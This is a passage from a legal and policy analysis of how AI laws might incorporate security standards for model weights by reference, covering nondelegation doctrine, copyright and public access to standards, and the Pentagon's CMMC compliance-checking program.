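Federal drug law contains a dynamic reference with no such agency control. Any article listed in the United States Pharmacopeia counts as a drug, and a drug sold under a listed name is adulterated if its strength, quality or purity departs from the Pharmacopeia's standard. Selling adulterated drugs can be a crime. The Pharmacopeia's publisher, a private nonprofit founded in 1820, therefore changes the law when it revises the book.

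Stark (2018) argues in the *Food and Drug Law Journal* that this arrangement is unconstitutional because Congress gave the publisher no intelligible principle to follow and no agency can modify or veto its standards. Barry Cadden made a similar argument in a criminal case. He had co-founded a pharmacy whose contaminated steroid injections caused a 2012 meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. He asked the court to dismiss several charges because they depended on rules that a private organization had written.

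Defenders of the drug law appeal to precedent and practical necessity. Congress first adopted the arrangement in 1906, and no court struck it down in the next 110 years. Stark replies that judges have often avoided the question or interpreted the statute creatively.

Stark has the better legal argument, and the FCC decision seems to strengthen it, because the Pharmacopeia's revisions take effect without any agency's approval. But judges will probably hesitate to disrupt a system that drug safety has depended on for more than a century. A new law requiring AI developers to follow the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 would resemble the drug law but would not have that history to protect it.

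A more recent case about Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, supports references to future standards. A 2002 federal rule required an actuary to certify states' payments to private insurers under standards set by the private Actuarial Standards Board. In 2015 the board issued a standard requiring those payments to cover the insurers' taxes, and several states sued. The Fifth Circuit (2021) upheld the federal rule. It called incorporating private standards "a common and accepted practice" and warned that a ruling for the states would endanger more than a thousand regulations. It also found that the health department had reviewed the board's standards and still made the final decision on each state's contract.

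However, the court relied on a 2002 review, 13 years before the disputed standard existed. It also thought the standard only restated a duty that states already had. The decision is therefore weaker support for a reference that lets a private body add something new, such as a hardware limit. Because the states had sued too late, the court did not decide whether the department should have asked for public comment.

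The Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal in *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. Justice Alito (2022), joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed with that decision for procedural reasons but argued that a private group had made what was "essentially a legislative determination", costing states hundreds of millions of dollars. The same three justices dissented in the FCC case. They are two votes short of a majority, but Congress has good reason to avoid giving them a suitable case.

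### Why states resist future standards

The federal nondelegation doctrine limits Congress and federal agencies. A state AI law must satisfy that state's own constitution, and state judges have been more willing than federal judges to strike down references to outside standards.

*The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (Postell and May, 2022) reports that most states allow a statute to incorporate a definition or rule as it stands when the statute is enacted. This has the same effect as copying the text into the statute. When a statute incorporates future versions, legislators vote for text that nobody has written yet, and many state courts see that as handing over the power to legislate.

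Courts in Pennsylvania and Kansas have accepted the whole argument that the developer's lawyers would make. In 2017, Pennsylvania's highest court considered a workers' compensation statute that required doctors to rate injuries using guidelines from the American Medical Association, a private body. The court said legislators could adopt guidelines that already existed but could not incorporate later changes "sight unseen". It also thought delegating to a private body raised concerns that delegating to a state agency did not. Kansas judges likewise rejected a law that let a private accrediting organization decide which pharmacy graduates could register.

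Some state courts have rejected laws that rely on outside standards even when the federal government, rather than a private body, sets them. Arizona's supreme court rejected a statute in 1978 because it incorporated future federal rules on welfare fraud, and Oklahoma's did the same in 1995 with a law that tied wages to figures from the US Department of Labor. But most state courts have upheld occupational licensing laws against such challenges.

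Texas has the most detailed test for delegating power to private bodies. Its supreme court created the test in 1997 when it struck down a program that let cotton growers propose pest-control zones and charge other growers for the work. Judges now consider eight questions, including whether a state agency can review the private body's decisions, whether the people affected are adequately represented, and whether the body has a financial interest in the outcome. The other five concern the body's expertise, the breadth of its power, the legislature's guidance, whether it can create crimes, and whether it can apply the rules to individuals.

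State courts give state agencies much more freedom than they give private standards bodies. Postell and May found only ten states with a relatively strong doctrine against delegating regulatory power to agencies, and even in those states courts seldom strike down a statute on that ground. A legislature can therefore avoid much of the delegation risk by naming a fixed edition of a standard and letting a state agency adopt later ones.

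### California, New York and Illinois

In California, *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013) observed that no court had approved the incorporation of future statutes. Five years later, the state's court of appeal approved a similar arrangement under Proposition 65, a voter-approved law that requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list. The state must add any substance that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies as a carcinogen. Monsanto's *Petition for Review* objected that California had listed glyphosate, the company's weed killer, without any independent state review.

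Monsanto lost its challenge to Proposition 65 at trial and on appeal, and the California Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to NRDC's *California Supreme Court Denies Hearing for Monsanto Challenge to Prop 65*. The trial judge explained that the voters and the legislature had "made the fundamental policy decision", according to the law firm Mintz. The cancer agency made only a technical finding, and on this view an outsider who determines a fact does not change the law.

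That reasoning would help a California statute that required developers to stop the attackers described in SL3 and let a technical body determine which measures do so. It applies less well to ISO, because ISO's members also have to decide how much expense and inconvenience a security measure is worth, while whether a chemical causes cancer is mainly a question of fact.

California's constitution also bars ballot measures from assigning functions to a private corporation by name, according to National Law Review's *Court Holds International Cancer Agency Is Not A Private Corporation* (2018). The court held that the rule did not apply to the cancer agency because it is an international public body, but the rule might bar an initiative that named ISO. It does not cover statutes that the legislature passes without sending them to voters.

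New York's constitution has an unusual clause, Article III, section 16, that forbids a statute to make "any existing law" part of itself "except by inserting it in such act", apparently so that legislators can see what they are enacting. The clause does not seem to cover a NIST catalog or an ISO standard, because neither is a law, but it could be a problem for a bill that incorporated a federal statute or regulation.

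New York courts also struck down a comprehensive smoking code in 1987, and later New York City's limit on large sugary drinks, because health officials had exceeded their authority. If a New York agency imposed the whole SL5 Standard under a general power to promote AI safety, developers could challenge it on the same ground. The legislature should therefore give the agency express power over the security of model weights.

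From 1977, Illinois required a statute delegating power to an agency to identify whom the agency could regulate, what harm it should prevent and what means it could use. The state's supreme court soon struck down a law that let an official set "reasonable" rates for cashing checks, because legislators had not identified the harm. Within a few years, the court had returned to a looser requirement of "intelligible standards". These cases concern state agencies, so they give little guidance on a standard that ISO may revise. Legislators could still easily meet the old test by naming large frontier developers, the theft of model weights and the kinds of controls the agency may require.

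The weight-security and standards clauses in the three states' current AI laws do not raise the delegation problem, because they let developers choose which standards to use. The problem would arise if a legislature instead required developers to follow the latest edition of a named document.

### Minor updates only: the Minnesota cars

In 2021 Minnesota's pollution agency adopted California's emission rules for new cars "as amended". Car dealers sued, arguing that any change California made, however drastic, would automatically bind Minnesota. The state's court of appeals took the objection seriously but upheld the dynamic reference.

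In *Minnesota Automobile Dealers Association v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, Segal (2023) wrote for the court that the clause "could result in an improper delegation if read too broadly". The agency offered a narrower reading, saying that California made only "minor housekeeping updates" to existing sections and put major changes in new sections, which Minnesota's rule did not incorporate. The court accepted this and upheld the reference because, on that reading, it did not let California change anything important. The court added that if California ever made a major change to an existing section, the agency would have to start a new rulemaking before Minnesota could adopt it.

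Federal law also gave Minnesota a strong reason to keep up with California, because states that choose California's emission standards over the federal ones must keep their rules identical to California's. The court relied on a 1984 decision about small business loans, in which the state's highest court let Minnesota use a federal definition of "small business" as amended from time to time. It did so partly because coordination was useful and partly because a state agency still decided who received a loan.

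A state law on model weights would have less need to match NIST's standards, since nothing requires a state to copy them. Separating minor changes from major ones would also be harder. The three entries that NIST added to SP 800-53 in August 2025 might count as minor, and Revision 3 of SP 800-171 would surely be major. But if a new edition changed only one number, cutting the time allowed for installing a security update from 30 days to 24 hours, a developer might need a larger security team to comply.

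The Minnesota court declined to say exactly which changes count as minor, so companies might have to wait for a lawsuit to find out. A legislature could do better by defining minor changes in the statute, for instance as corrections that neither add nor remove a duty.

### Four references in a state AI law

The following table applies these cases to four versions of a state law on weight security.

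| What the law requires or accepts | Who can change the text | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| The current version of NIST SP 800-53 | A federal agency | High in states like Arizona and Oklahoma, moderate elsewhere |
| The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 | A private international body | High in states like Pennsylvania and Texas |
| The latest SL5 Standard | A nonprofit whose members include staff of regulated companies | Highest |
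| Federal guidance that a state agency has designated | A federal agency, after the state has chosen the document | Lowest, especially if the designation names a fixed version |

Congress would have little trouble incorporating NIST SP 800-53 by reference, because NIST is a federal agency that Congress can instruct. State legislatures don't have that power over NIST, and the Arizona and Oklahoma cases show that a reference to future versions of a standard can be invalid even when a public body writes the standard. NIST also revises SP 800-53 mainly for the federal government's own systems, so its staff could change the duties of private AI companies without having considered those companies. In a more lenient state, lawyers could defend the reference as a way of coordinating with federal practice, as Minnesota did in the loan case.

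ISO has the expertise that Texas judges look for, but no state official can review its decisions before they take effect, and its members are not accountable to anyone in the state. The state could argue that ISO's management standard lets companies choose most of their measures, so a new edition changes their duties only slightly. That argument would be weaker for a future ISO standard that prescribed particular controls.

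A law that references whichever draft the SL5 Task Force has published most recently comes closest to the arrangement in *Carter Coal*. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the first draft, and a later version could impose costs on their competitors. The comparison isn't exact, because a statute gave the coal producers their power directly, while the Task Force publishes a voluntary document. But if a legislature made every new version binding, a smaller developer could fairly say that its rivals' employees were helping to write its legal duties. Referencing only version 0.1 would be much safer legally, but that version is too incomplete to serve as a law.

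**Designated federal guidance.** California and Illinois already let developers opt in to federal guidance that a state agency designates, though California does so only for incident reports. This method has two advantages. The state agency decides whether the federal document meets criteria in the statute, and the document binds a developer only if it opts in, so the developer could not easily complain that an outsider had imposed new duties on it. But if the designation covers later versions, federal officials who weaken the guidance also weaken what the state accepts. The state agency should therefore designate a dated version and examine each replacement.

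In each of the first three cases, the legislature could reduce the risk by adopting a dated edition and giving a state agency power to adopt later ones. The statute should include criteria for that decision, such as whether the revision makes model weights harder to steal. For a state law, this is safer than the toy safety model, in which additions become binding if the agency does nothing. A Pennsylvania judge could easily see the agency's silence as another way of adopting a text without reviewing it. However, a slow agency would delay the adoption of later editions.

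### Who sits on the committee

Even a lawful delegation can put the wrong people in charge. The people who write security standards need to know how frontier developers store and use model weights, and most people with that knowledge work for those developers. Frontier developers supplied nearly half of the experts behind RAND's security levels. Excluding their employees would probably produce a worse standard, but including them lets the companies help decide how much security the law will require.

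Participation is also expensive. An ISO project can last three years. If it takes a tenth of an engineer's time, the employer loses almost four months of that engineer's work and may also have to pay for travel. A frontier developer can easily afford this and could send several people, but a small AI company or a civil liberties group may have no security engineer to send. The text can therefore reflect the views of those who can attend, even if everyone acts honestly.

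Companies could keep a standard weak, which would save all of them money, or add expensive measures that they already have and smaller rivals lack. The nondelegation doctrine mainly helps with the second problem, because a rival facing a fine has a good reason to sue. A weak standard puts the public at risk, but the developers it binds have no reason to challenge it. People who might someday suffer from a stolen model would struggle to show a court that they had already been harmed.

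Defenders of standards bodies can answer that an agency approves the text. This is a good reply if the agency has engineers who read each revision and are prepared to reject it. But the FCC case shows that an agency can meet the legal test while approving everything it receives. Bremer found that agencies lack the staff to examine every revision, so some approvals may involve little real review.

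They can also point out that the legislature can repeal the reference at any time. That is true of almost any delegation, including the one in *Carter Coal*, so it cannot show that a delegation is lawful. It does let voters hold legislators responsible. But repeal usually takes a majority in two chambers and a governor's signature, and few voters will ever hear that a committee has dropped two-person approval from a security standard.

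Open procedures are a better answer, though more so for some bodies than for others. NIST publishes its drafts for free and accepts comments from anyone, including people who could never join a committee. At ISO, the national members vote, so an outsider first has to persuade one of them. The SL5 Task Force accepts feedback by email, but neither it nor NIST has to follow the comments it receives.

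A legislature can improve on all of these procedures without writing the standard itself. It could refuse to adopt any text unless the standards body publishes the drafters' names and employers and its reasons for removing any control. It could also pay independent security experts to take part, and require the agency to ask them directly whether each revision would make the weights easier to steal.

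## Public access to standards that have become law

NIST publishes its finished standards for free, but ISO sells most of its own. The reseller GRC Solutions lists ISO/IEC 27001 at $149 on its product page, *ISO/IEC 27001 2022 Standard*. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the companion document, ISO/IEC 27002.

If a legislature required developers to comply with ISO/IEC 27001, people would in effect have to pay $149 to read the law, which few would defend. But private standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copyrighted documents, and many warn that they couldn't keep writing standards if every legislature that adopted one made it free. RAND and the SL5 Task Force avoid this problem because they publish their texts for free.

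A document that is free to read is not always free to copy. US copyright does not cover documents that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so a state could copy SP 800-53's control on two-person approval word for word into its own statute. RAND, however, is a private organization and keeps the copyright in its report.

### What American courts have decided

Federal agencies can incorporate a document by reference only if it is "reasonably available," but it does not have to be free, and agencies have incorporated many standards that their publishers sell. States have their own policies on access, so a state AI law could incorporate ISO/IEC 27001 even though readers would have to buy it.

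People who object to limits on public access to these standards have mostly posted them online and waited for the publisher to complain. The Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for Congress, finds that after decades of these disputes, courts still disagree on whether a standard keeps its copyright once it becomes law.

Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two Texas towns, which had adopted a private organization's model code, on his noncommercial website. In 2002 the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Veeck* that the codes had entered the public domain when they became law. It reasoned that nobody can hold copyright in the law, and that the text of an adopted code is a fact about what the law is, which copyright does not protect. Six judges dissented. The majority limited its ruling to a code that its author had promoted for use as legislation, and did not decide what happens when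 a law only refers to an outside standard. A statute requiring developers to comply with ISO/IEC 27001 would make this kind of reference. The same court has since applied *Veeck* to Canadian standards that Canadian law incorporates by reference, which suggests it now reads the rule more broadly.

Two other federal appeals courts reached the opposite conclusion in the 1990s. The Second Circuit let the publisher of a guide to used car prices keep its copyright even though state insurance law relied on the guide, partly because the court worried that the government would otherwise be taking private property without paying. The Ninth Circuit ruled the same way on the American Medical Association's list of medical procedures, noting that nobody seemed to have trouble getting a copy. New York and California, two of the states that already regulate frontier developers, are in the Second and Ninth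 Circuits respectively, so naming a standard in a law there does not automatically end its copyright.

In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that legislators and judges cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties. The nonprofit Public.Resource.Org had posted Georgia's official annotated code online. LexisNexis had written the annotations for a state commission, but the Court treated them as the legislature's work. The majority wrote that "no one can own the law", but its rule depends on who the author is. The Court did not decide the status of a standard that a private body writes independently and a legislature later adopts. If a legislature commissioned its own standard on model weights, as Georgia commissioned its annotations, anyone would probably be free to copy the text.

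Since then, most courts have avoided the question of ownership and asked whether posting the standard is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the harm to the owner's market. In 2013 ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards. The trial court found fair use for 184 of the 217 standards, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2023. That decision protects noncommercial posting of standards as the law incorporates them, but it leaves the copyright in place and does not settle whether the Constitution guarantees free access. It also does not require anyone to post a standard, so readers still have to buy ISO/IEC 27001 if no volunteer puts it online.

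On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit extended similar protection to a business (Reporters Committee, *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*). UpCodes lets anyone with an account read building standards for free and sells extra tools to subscribers. The court thought UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defense and refused to order it to take down ten ASTM standards, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). Philadelphia had adopted the standards only indirectly, through a private building code that cites them. The decision therefore helps with standards that cite other standards, as RAND's levels do.

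The court also let UpCodes post the non-mandatory passages in those standards, because they help readers understand the binding parts. The ruling probably would not cover ISO/IEC 27002, a separate document, if a law named only ISO/IEC 27001.

The ruling is preliminary, and the court said it knew too little about how much money ASTM was losing. ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards with newer editions, so UpCodes was mostly giving away old editions. Under a dynamic reference, the law would always adopt the edition ISO was currently selling, so ISO could show lost sales much more easily. A legislature that wants free copies to circulate therefore has a small extra reason to name a fixed edition.

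Copyright owners dislike the decision. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the judges confused UpCodes' stated mission with what it did, which was to republish nearly identical text. The criticism has some force, since a reader gets the same standard from UpCodes as from ASTM. But UpCodes could not tell people what the law requires without copying it. In another case against UpCodes, over fire codes, a trial judge found too many disputed facts to decide on fair use, and the parties settled.

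### The Pro Codes Act

The U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) could settle part of this if Congress passes it. It would let a standards body keep its copyright in a standard that becomes law, provided the body posts the incorporated text online for free within a reasonable time, with a searchable table of contents and index. The body could require readers to open an account and would not have to let them print or download the text. Anyone who accused a standards body of breaking these conditions would have to prove it.

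Standards bodies disagree about the bill. Pauley testified to the House Judiciary Committee that the National Fire Protection Association strongly supports it. The association already lets people read its codes online for free, so the bill would change little for it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME 2026) told the same committee in April that the bill would force nonprofits to give away their work. Public-access groups also oppose the bill, because it would protect copyright in standards that have become law and let publishers restrict how people use the text. The bill had not moved past introduction by the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's tracker page, *Pro Codes Act of 2026*.

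The bill would cover any federal, state or local law that refers to a standard without reprinting it. Ohio's safe harbor for data breaches names the ISO/IEC 27000 family, so ISO might have to post those documents for American readers even if no AI law mentioned them. The Congressional Research Service notes that an earlier version with the same main provisions would have left groups like Public.Resource.Org free to make fair use or constitutional arguments. The litigation could therefore continue.

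### Europe's right to ask for a copy

European law gives people a right to request documents from the Commission. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and another nonprofit, Right to Know, used this right to ask for four harmonized standards on toys and chemicals. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyrights, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

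On March 5, 2024, the Court of Justice reversed that result, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* calls the decision a landmark and takes its central point to be that harmonized standards form part of EU law. On the day of the judgment, CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the judges had not questioned the copyright itself.

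Europeans have a different kind of access from Americans. The D.C. Circuit lets a nonprofit post a standard but does not require the government to supply one. The Court of Justice made it very hard for the Commission to refuse a request for access to a standard, but it did not require anyone to allow republication.

The Commission has since accepted the principle. In March 2026 one of its officials told a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee that the Court requires standards to be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026). The Commission's October proposal to speed up standard-setting, which is not yet law, would create online repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

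Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reports in *Common Specifications* that publishers' copyright restrictions have kept some standards from reaching the Commission. The Commission therefore can't disclose those standards, and presumably can't cite them in the Official Journal either. Without that citation, companies that follow the standards gain no presumption of conformity.

Public access is not yet a problem for rules on securing model weights, because the code of practice is free to read and the harmonized standard that might replace it does not exist. It could become a serious problem if CEN and CENELEC base that standard on ISO's texts. The 2024 ruling also would not help someone check a provider that defends its security with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, because ISO/IEC 27001 has not become a harmonized standard under the AI Act.

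### When part of the standard is secret

Unlike a standard sold for $149, a classified document is not available to the public at any price. Standards meant to stop foreign intelligence services are likely to borrow from the rules governments use to protect their secrets. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, cites many such rules, and most of them are public.

| Source | What it covers | Who can read it |
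|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, SP 800-161 and FIPS 140-3 | Controls, supply chains and encryption devices | Anyone, free from NIST |
| ICD 705 and its technical standards | Buildings for handling sensitive intelligence | Anyone, since the Director of National Intelligence publishes them |
| CNSSI 1253 and CNSSI 7003 | Choosing controls for national security systems, and protecting cables | Apparently anyone, since both are unclassified |
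| NSA 94-106 | Shielded enclosures | Apparently unclassified, though harder to get from an official source |
| TEMPEST guidance | Stopping leaks through electromagnetic signals | Partly classified |
| The SenL framework | Staff vetting and clearances | Up to the Task Force, which wrote it |

The SL5 draft repeats some of the most important figures from the documents it cites. For example, it states how much the shielding around the computers must weaken radio signals, so an engineer can learn that requirement without finding the NSA's specification. A legislature could require the standard to repeat the important figures from every document it cites.

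Keeping part of a standard secret raises a due process problem in the United States, where the government cannot punish people under a rule they had no fair chance to know. But notice matters most for those the rule binds, and under federal law actual notice can substitute for publication. A regulator could therefore probably give the secret part to a developer's security-cleared staff and enforce it against that developer.

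A 2006 Ninth Circuit decision gives limited support for this. The court rejected a traveler's complaint that the government would not show him its rule on airport identification, partly because airline staff had told him how to comply. He could choose a search instead of showing identification, and he risked missing a flight rather than being prosecuted. A developer facing a fine of $1 million a day, as the 2024 Senate bill proposed, would have a much better argument for seeing the exact text.

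Giving a company the text might still not be enough, because the company can't comply if its security chief may read the rule but may not describe it to the engineers who have to install the equipment. A fair law would let cleared staff pass on the instructions engineers need, start the compliance period when the company receives the text, require a record of which version it received, and allow a judge to read that version in private. It would also give small developers with no cleared staff a way to get staff cleared, because otherwise the secrecy rules could keep them out of the business.

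State laws should avoid classified sources. A state attorney general has no automatic right to see classified federal information and could sue a developer under a rule that nobody in the office is allowed to read. European regulators would have the same problem with classified American documents.

The case for keeping a developer's legal duties secret is much weaker than the case for keeping inspectors' full checklist secret, which a spy could use to learn what they don't check. Security engineers try to build systems that hold up even when an attacker knows how they work, and publishing the minimum time that copying the weights must take does not help anyone steal them. The government could keep what it knows about particular spies' methods in confidential advice, or share it with the testers who try to break in, without making it part of what the developer must do.

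### Who needs to read it

The price of standards is irrelevant to the companies these laws bind. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.00003 percent of it on a copy of ISO/IEC 27001. If the standard cited 36 others, as the fire code that OSHA considered did, buying them all at the same price would add about $5,400. The argument for free access should therefore rest on its benefits to people other than frontier developers.

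Smaller companies have a better claim to free access. A legislature might exempt start-ups and suppliers, but a large customer could still require them by contract to follow the standard. These companies could afford one copy, but the cost rises if several employees need access or the customer requires several standards.

Limits on reading and copying a standard are a bigger problem for researchers. NIST's control catalog and baselines are free, so anyone can check that the baselines leave out two-person approval. A critic of ISO/IEC 27001 has to buy each edition to compare them and then can't safely publish the two texts side by side. Judges will usually have a copy, since the parties can file one, but readers of the judgment may see only the sentences it quotes. An employee who suspects that their employer is breaking the law also needs to read the standard before deciding whether to report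 the company, and might not want to ask the company for its copy.

Journalists and voters rarely read security standards, but they can benefit when someone else does. This is one reason the Reporters Committee and 11 media organizations supported Public.Resource.Org in court. If a new edition of a standard dropped its requirement for two-person approval, a researcher could alert the public online.

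How much public access matters depends on what the standard contains. Free access to ISO/IEC 27001 would show the public what a company's managers have to consider. But the company's choice of controls is in its statement of applicability, which it does not have to publish, so a free copy of the standard wouldn't reveal whether, for example, two people must approve access to the model weights. Access matters far more when a law requires specific controls, because the public can then read what every developer has to do.

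### Ways to open the text

| Remedy | Who can read the full text | Can they copy it? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Anyone online, perhaps after registering | Usually not | The standards body, if it loses sales |
| A license that the government buys | Anyone | If the license allows it | Taxpayers |
| A public summary | Only people who buy the standard | Only the summary | The agency that writes it |
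| Choosing a free standard | Anyone | Yes for NIST, within limits for RAND | Whoever funded the author |

Read-only access would be enough for most people who want to look up one requirement. It is much less useful for comparing editions or checking hundreds of controls by computer. *An Updated Pro Codes Act*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues for passing the Pro Codes Act with stronger guarantees of access. For standards on securing model weights, the most useful addition would be permission for researchers to copy and compare the text.

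Licensing is fairer to the standards body. The Congressional Research Service describes one version in which the government would pay a set royalty whenever it incorporated a standard, and another in which groups that post standards would pay. The first seems better here, because a volunteer who wants to explain an AI law shouldn't have to pay ISO. The price could be a problem, though, because ISO sells ISO/IEC 27001 worldwide, and all of its customers could read a free copy on one state's website. ISO would presumably want compensation for far more than a few lost sales.

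Summaries are easy to write, and agencies should provide them, but they are a poor substitute for the law. For example, "Two people must approve sensitive actions" is a reasonable summary of SP 800-53's control on dual authorization, but it omits that the organization chooses which actions those are. A developer's lawyers would rely on that detail in a dispute.

The simplest remedy is to choose a free standard. For now, this involves little loss of security, because SP 800-53, which is free, suits model weights better than ISO/IEC 27001 once controls are added. That could change if ISO wrote a good standard specifically for weights. A legislature that wanted to adopt such a standard should negotiate public access before the vote, since ISO would have little reason to lower its price once the law required compliance.

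## How compliance is checked: the defense contractor precedent

A law can require developers to have two people approve every copy of their model weights, but someone still has to check that they do. The Pentagon has faced the same problem with SP 800-171. It first relied on contractors to assess themselves, then spent about six years building a system of outside checks. In July 2026 it suspended the main part of that system, four months before it was due to start.

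### Four kinds of proof

Under self-attestation, a company assesses itself and one of its managers signs the result. This is cheap and can cover thousands of companies, but the manager who signs may be responsible for a security failure, such as letting an administrator act alone to copy the model weights. Under private certification, the company pays an approved outside firm to test it against a named standard and decide whether to grant a certificate. Under government assessment, officials do the testing. They don't depend on the company for fees, but there are rarely enough of them.

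An independent audit also uses an outside firm, but the firm reports its findings and may have no pass mark to apply. It checks the company against whatever the law or contract specifies, so its findings will be vague if the law is vague.

### Scores that contractors gave themselves

Defense contractors, who must follow SP 800-171 under their contracts, assess themselves with a Pentagon scoring method. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements of Revision 2 scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, depending on its importance, and a contractor that meets none scores minus 203. According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a score of 88 is enough for "conditional" status. A contractor could score 88 with as many as 22 requirements unmet, if each was worth one point.

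The method lets the Pentagon compare companies by score, but the score covers only the requirements in SP 800-171. Those don't include two-person approval, so an AI developer could score a perfect 110 even if a single administrator could copy all its weights.

A contractor's actual security can be very poor. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance software company, reports that government assessors gave LOGZONE, an Alabama firm with two Navy contracts, a score of minus 170. The firm had lost 280 of the 313 points it could lose. We can't infer from one score how many other contractors have security this poor, especially since the government probably doesn't choose whom to assess at random.

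*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two surveys of defense contractors whose findings largely match the title. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services, so they have an interest in finding contractors unprepared.

### Outside assessors, and then a pause

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to require evidence of compliance from contractors instead of taking their word for it. It began with a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon finalized it only in autumn 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Purdue MEP, a university program that advises manufacturers, lists the four statuses in CMMC's contract clause as Level 1 by self-assessment, Level 2 by self-assessment, Level 2 with a certificate from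 a private assessment firm, and Level 3 with an assessment by the government. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171.

The Pentagon planned to introduce these in phases. Phase I, which began in November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase II would have brought in private certificates from November 10, 2026, but on July 13 the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the phase was suspended. The department kept the self-assessments, "select government-led assessments" and the contract clause that requires SP 800-171. Secureframe reports that during the pause, contracting officers may require only the self-assessed statuses and must remove demands for private or government certification from active solicitations.

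Cost was one reason for suspending the certificates. Secureframe cites Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs about $593,800 for a small company that gets a certificate and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. If those figures are right, the suspension saves each company about $205,000, or roughly a third, but most of the cost remains. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* that industry executives had warned the rule was driving small suppliers out of military work.

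The other reason was a shortage of assessors, as the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) acknowledges. In March 2026 there were 103 authorized assessment firms, and contractors held 1,074 Level 2 certificates, according to Secureframe. The Pentagon said its requirements affected more than 120,000 small businesses. Even if only a third of those needed a certificate, each assessment firm would have had to do nearly 400 assessments. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who thought the program needed thousands of assessors.

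The November deadline was less abrupt than this suggests. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, said in June that only new solicitations would start to require certificates from that date, and that existing contracts would not change midway. A slower introduction might have dealt with much of the shortage. In its response to the Pentagon's review, the Cyber AB insisted that there is no substitute for outside checks, but it has an interest in saying so because its job is to accredit assessors.

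SC Media reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 companies and groups that responded to the review supported the pause. Many of them were contractors who would have had to pay for certificates. By October 27 the task force running the review had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A separate rule proposed for all federal agencies would also rely on contractors' own attestations, with no outside assessment.

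Some large contractors still want more from their suppliers. In April, L3Harris's missile business told suppliers that handle sensitive data to send proof of certification by July 30. Lockheed Martin is less strict and lets suppliers with Level 2 status skip a risk questionnaire, even if they assessed themselves.

The episode matters for model weights because section 1513 of the 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to build its AI security framework as an extension of programs such as CMMC. If that extension took as long as CMMC did, it would be ready in late 2031.

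### When the statement is false

With Phase II suspended, the government depends more on punishing contractors who lie. Its main tool is the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A contractor risks a suit under the Act if it bills for work under a contract that requires SP 800-171 while knowing that it has not implemented the standard.

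LOGZONE settled one such case in June 2026 for $507,144. The government alleged that the company had failed to implement required controls from May 2021 to March 2025, which suggests how long a false assurance can last when nobody checks it. The settlement was smaller than the estimated cost of getting certified. LOGZONE's own certification costs may have been different, and it presumably had legal bills too, but a small contractor comparing those two numbers might decide to risk a settlement rather than get certified.

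The Act covers false claims for federal money, so it could reach a developer that sells the Pentagon a model and lies about protecting the weights. It doesn't cover lies to a state regulator or the public. Illinois fills part of this gap by prohibiting large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A security chief who signed a statement without checking the access logs would have trouble showing that it was reasonable.

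### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate leaves out

A frontier developer might prefer to show a regulator an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which many business customers already ask for. Before issuing one, an accredited auditor reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks every year. It is reasonable evidence that managers run a working process for assessing and treating security risks.

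But the company proposes the certificate's scope, which may not cover the weights. A scope such as "the provision of AI services to business customers" would include the servers that answer customers but could leave out the research cluster where the company trains its next model. California and Illinois are concerned with *unreleased* weights, which would be on the excluded machines.

A regulator should therefore ask for the certificate along with the scope statement, the auditor's findings and the statement of applicability, which shows which controls the company left out. A legislature could go further and set the scope itself, for example as every system that stores or can read the weights, including suppliers' systems.

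CMMC works more like this, because a contractor's status must cover the information systems it uses to perform the contract. Contractors still find the boundary confusing, and several industry groups told the Pentagon that unclear labeling of sensitive data was one of the biggest causes of cost. AI developers would find the boundary easier to draw because they know which files are weights, but they would need a rule for checkpoints and smaller models derived from the main one.

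### What an Illinois auditor would measure

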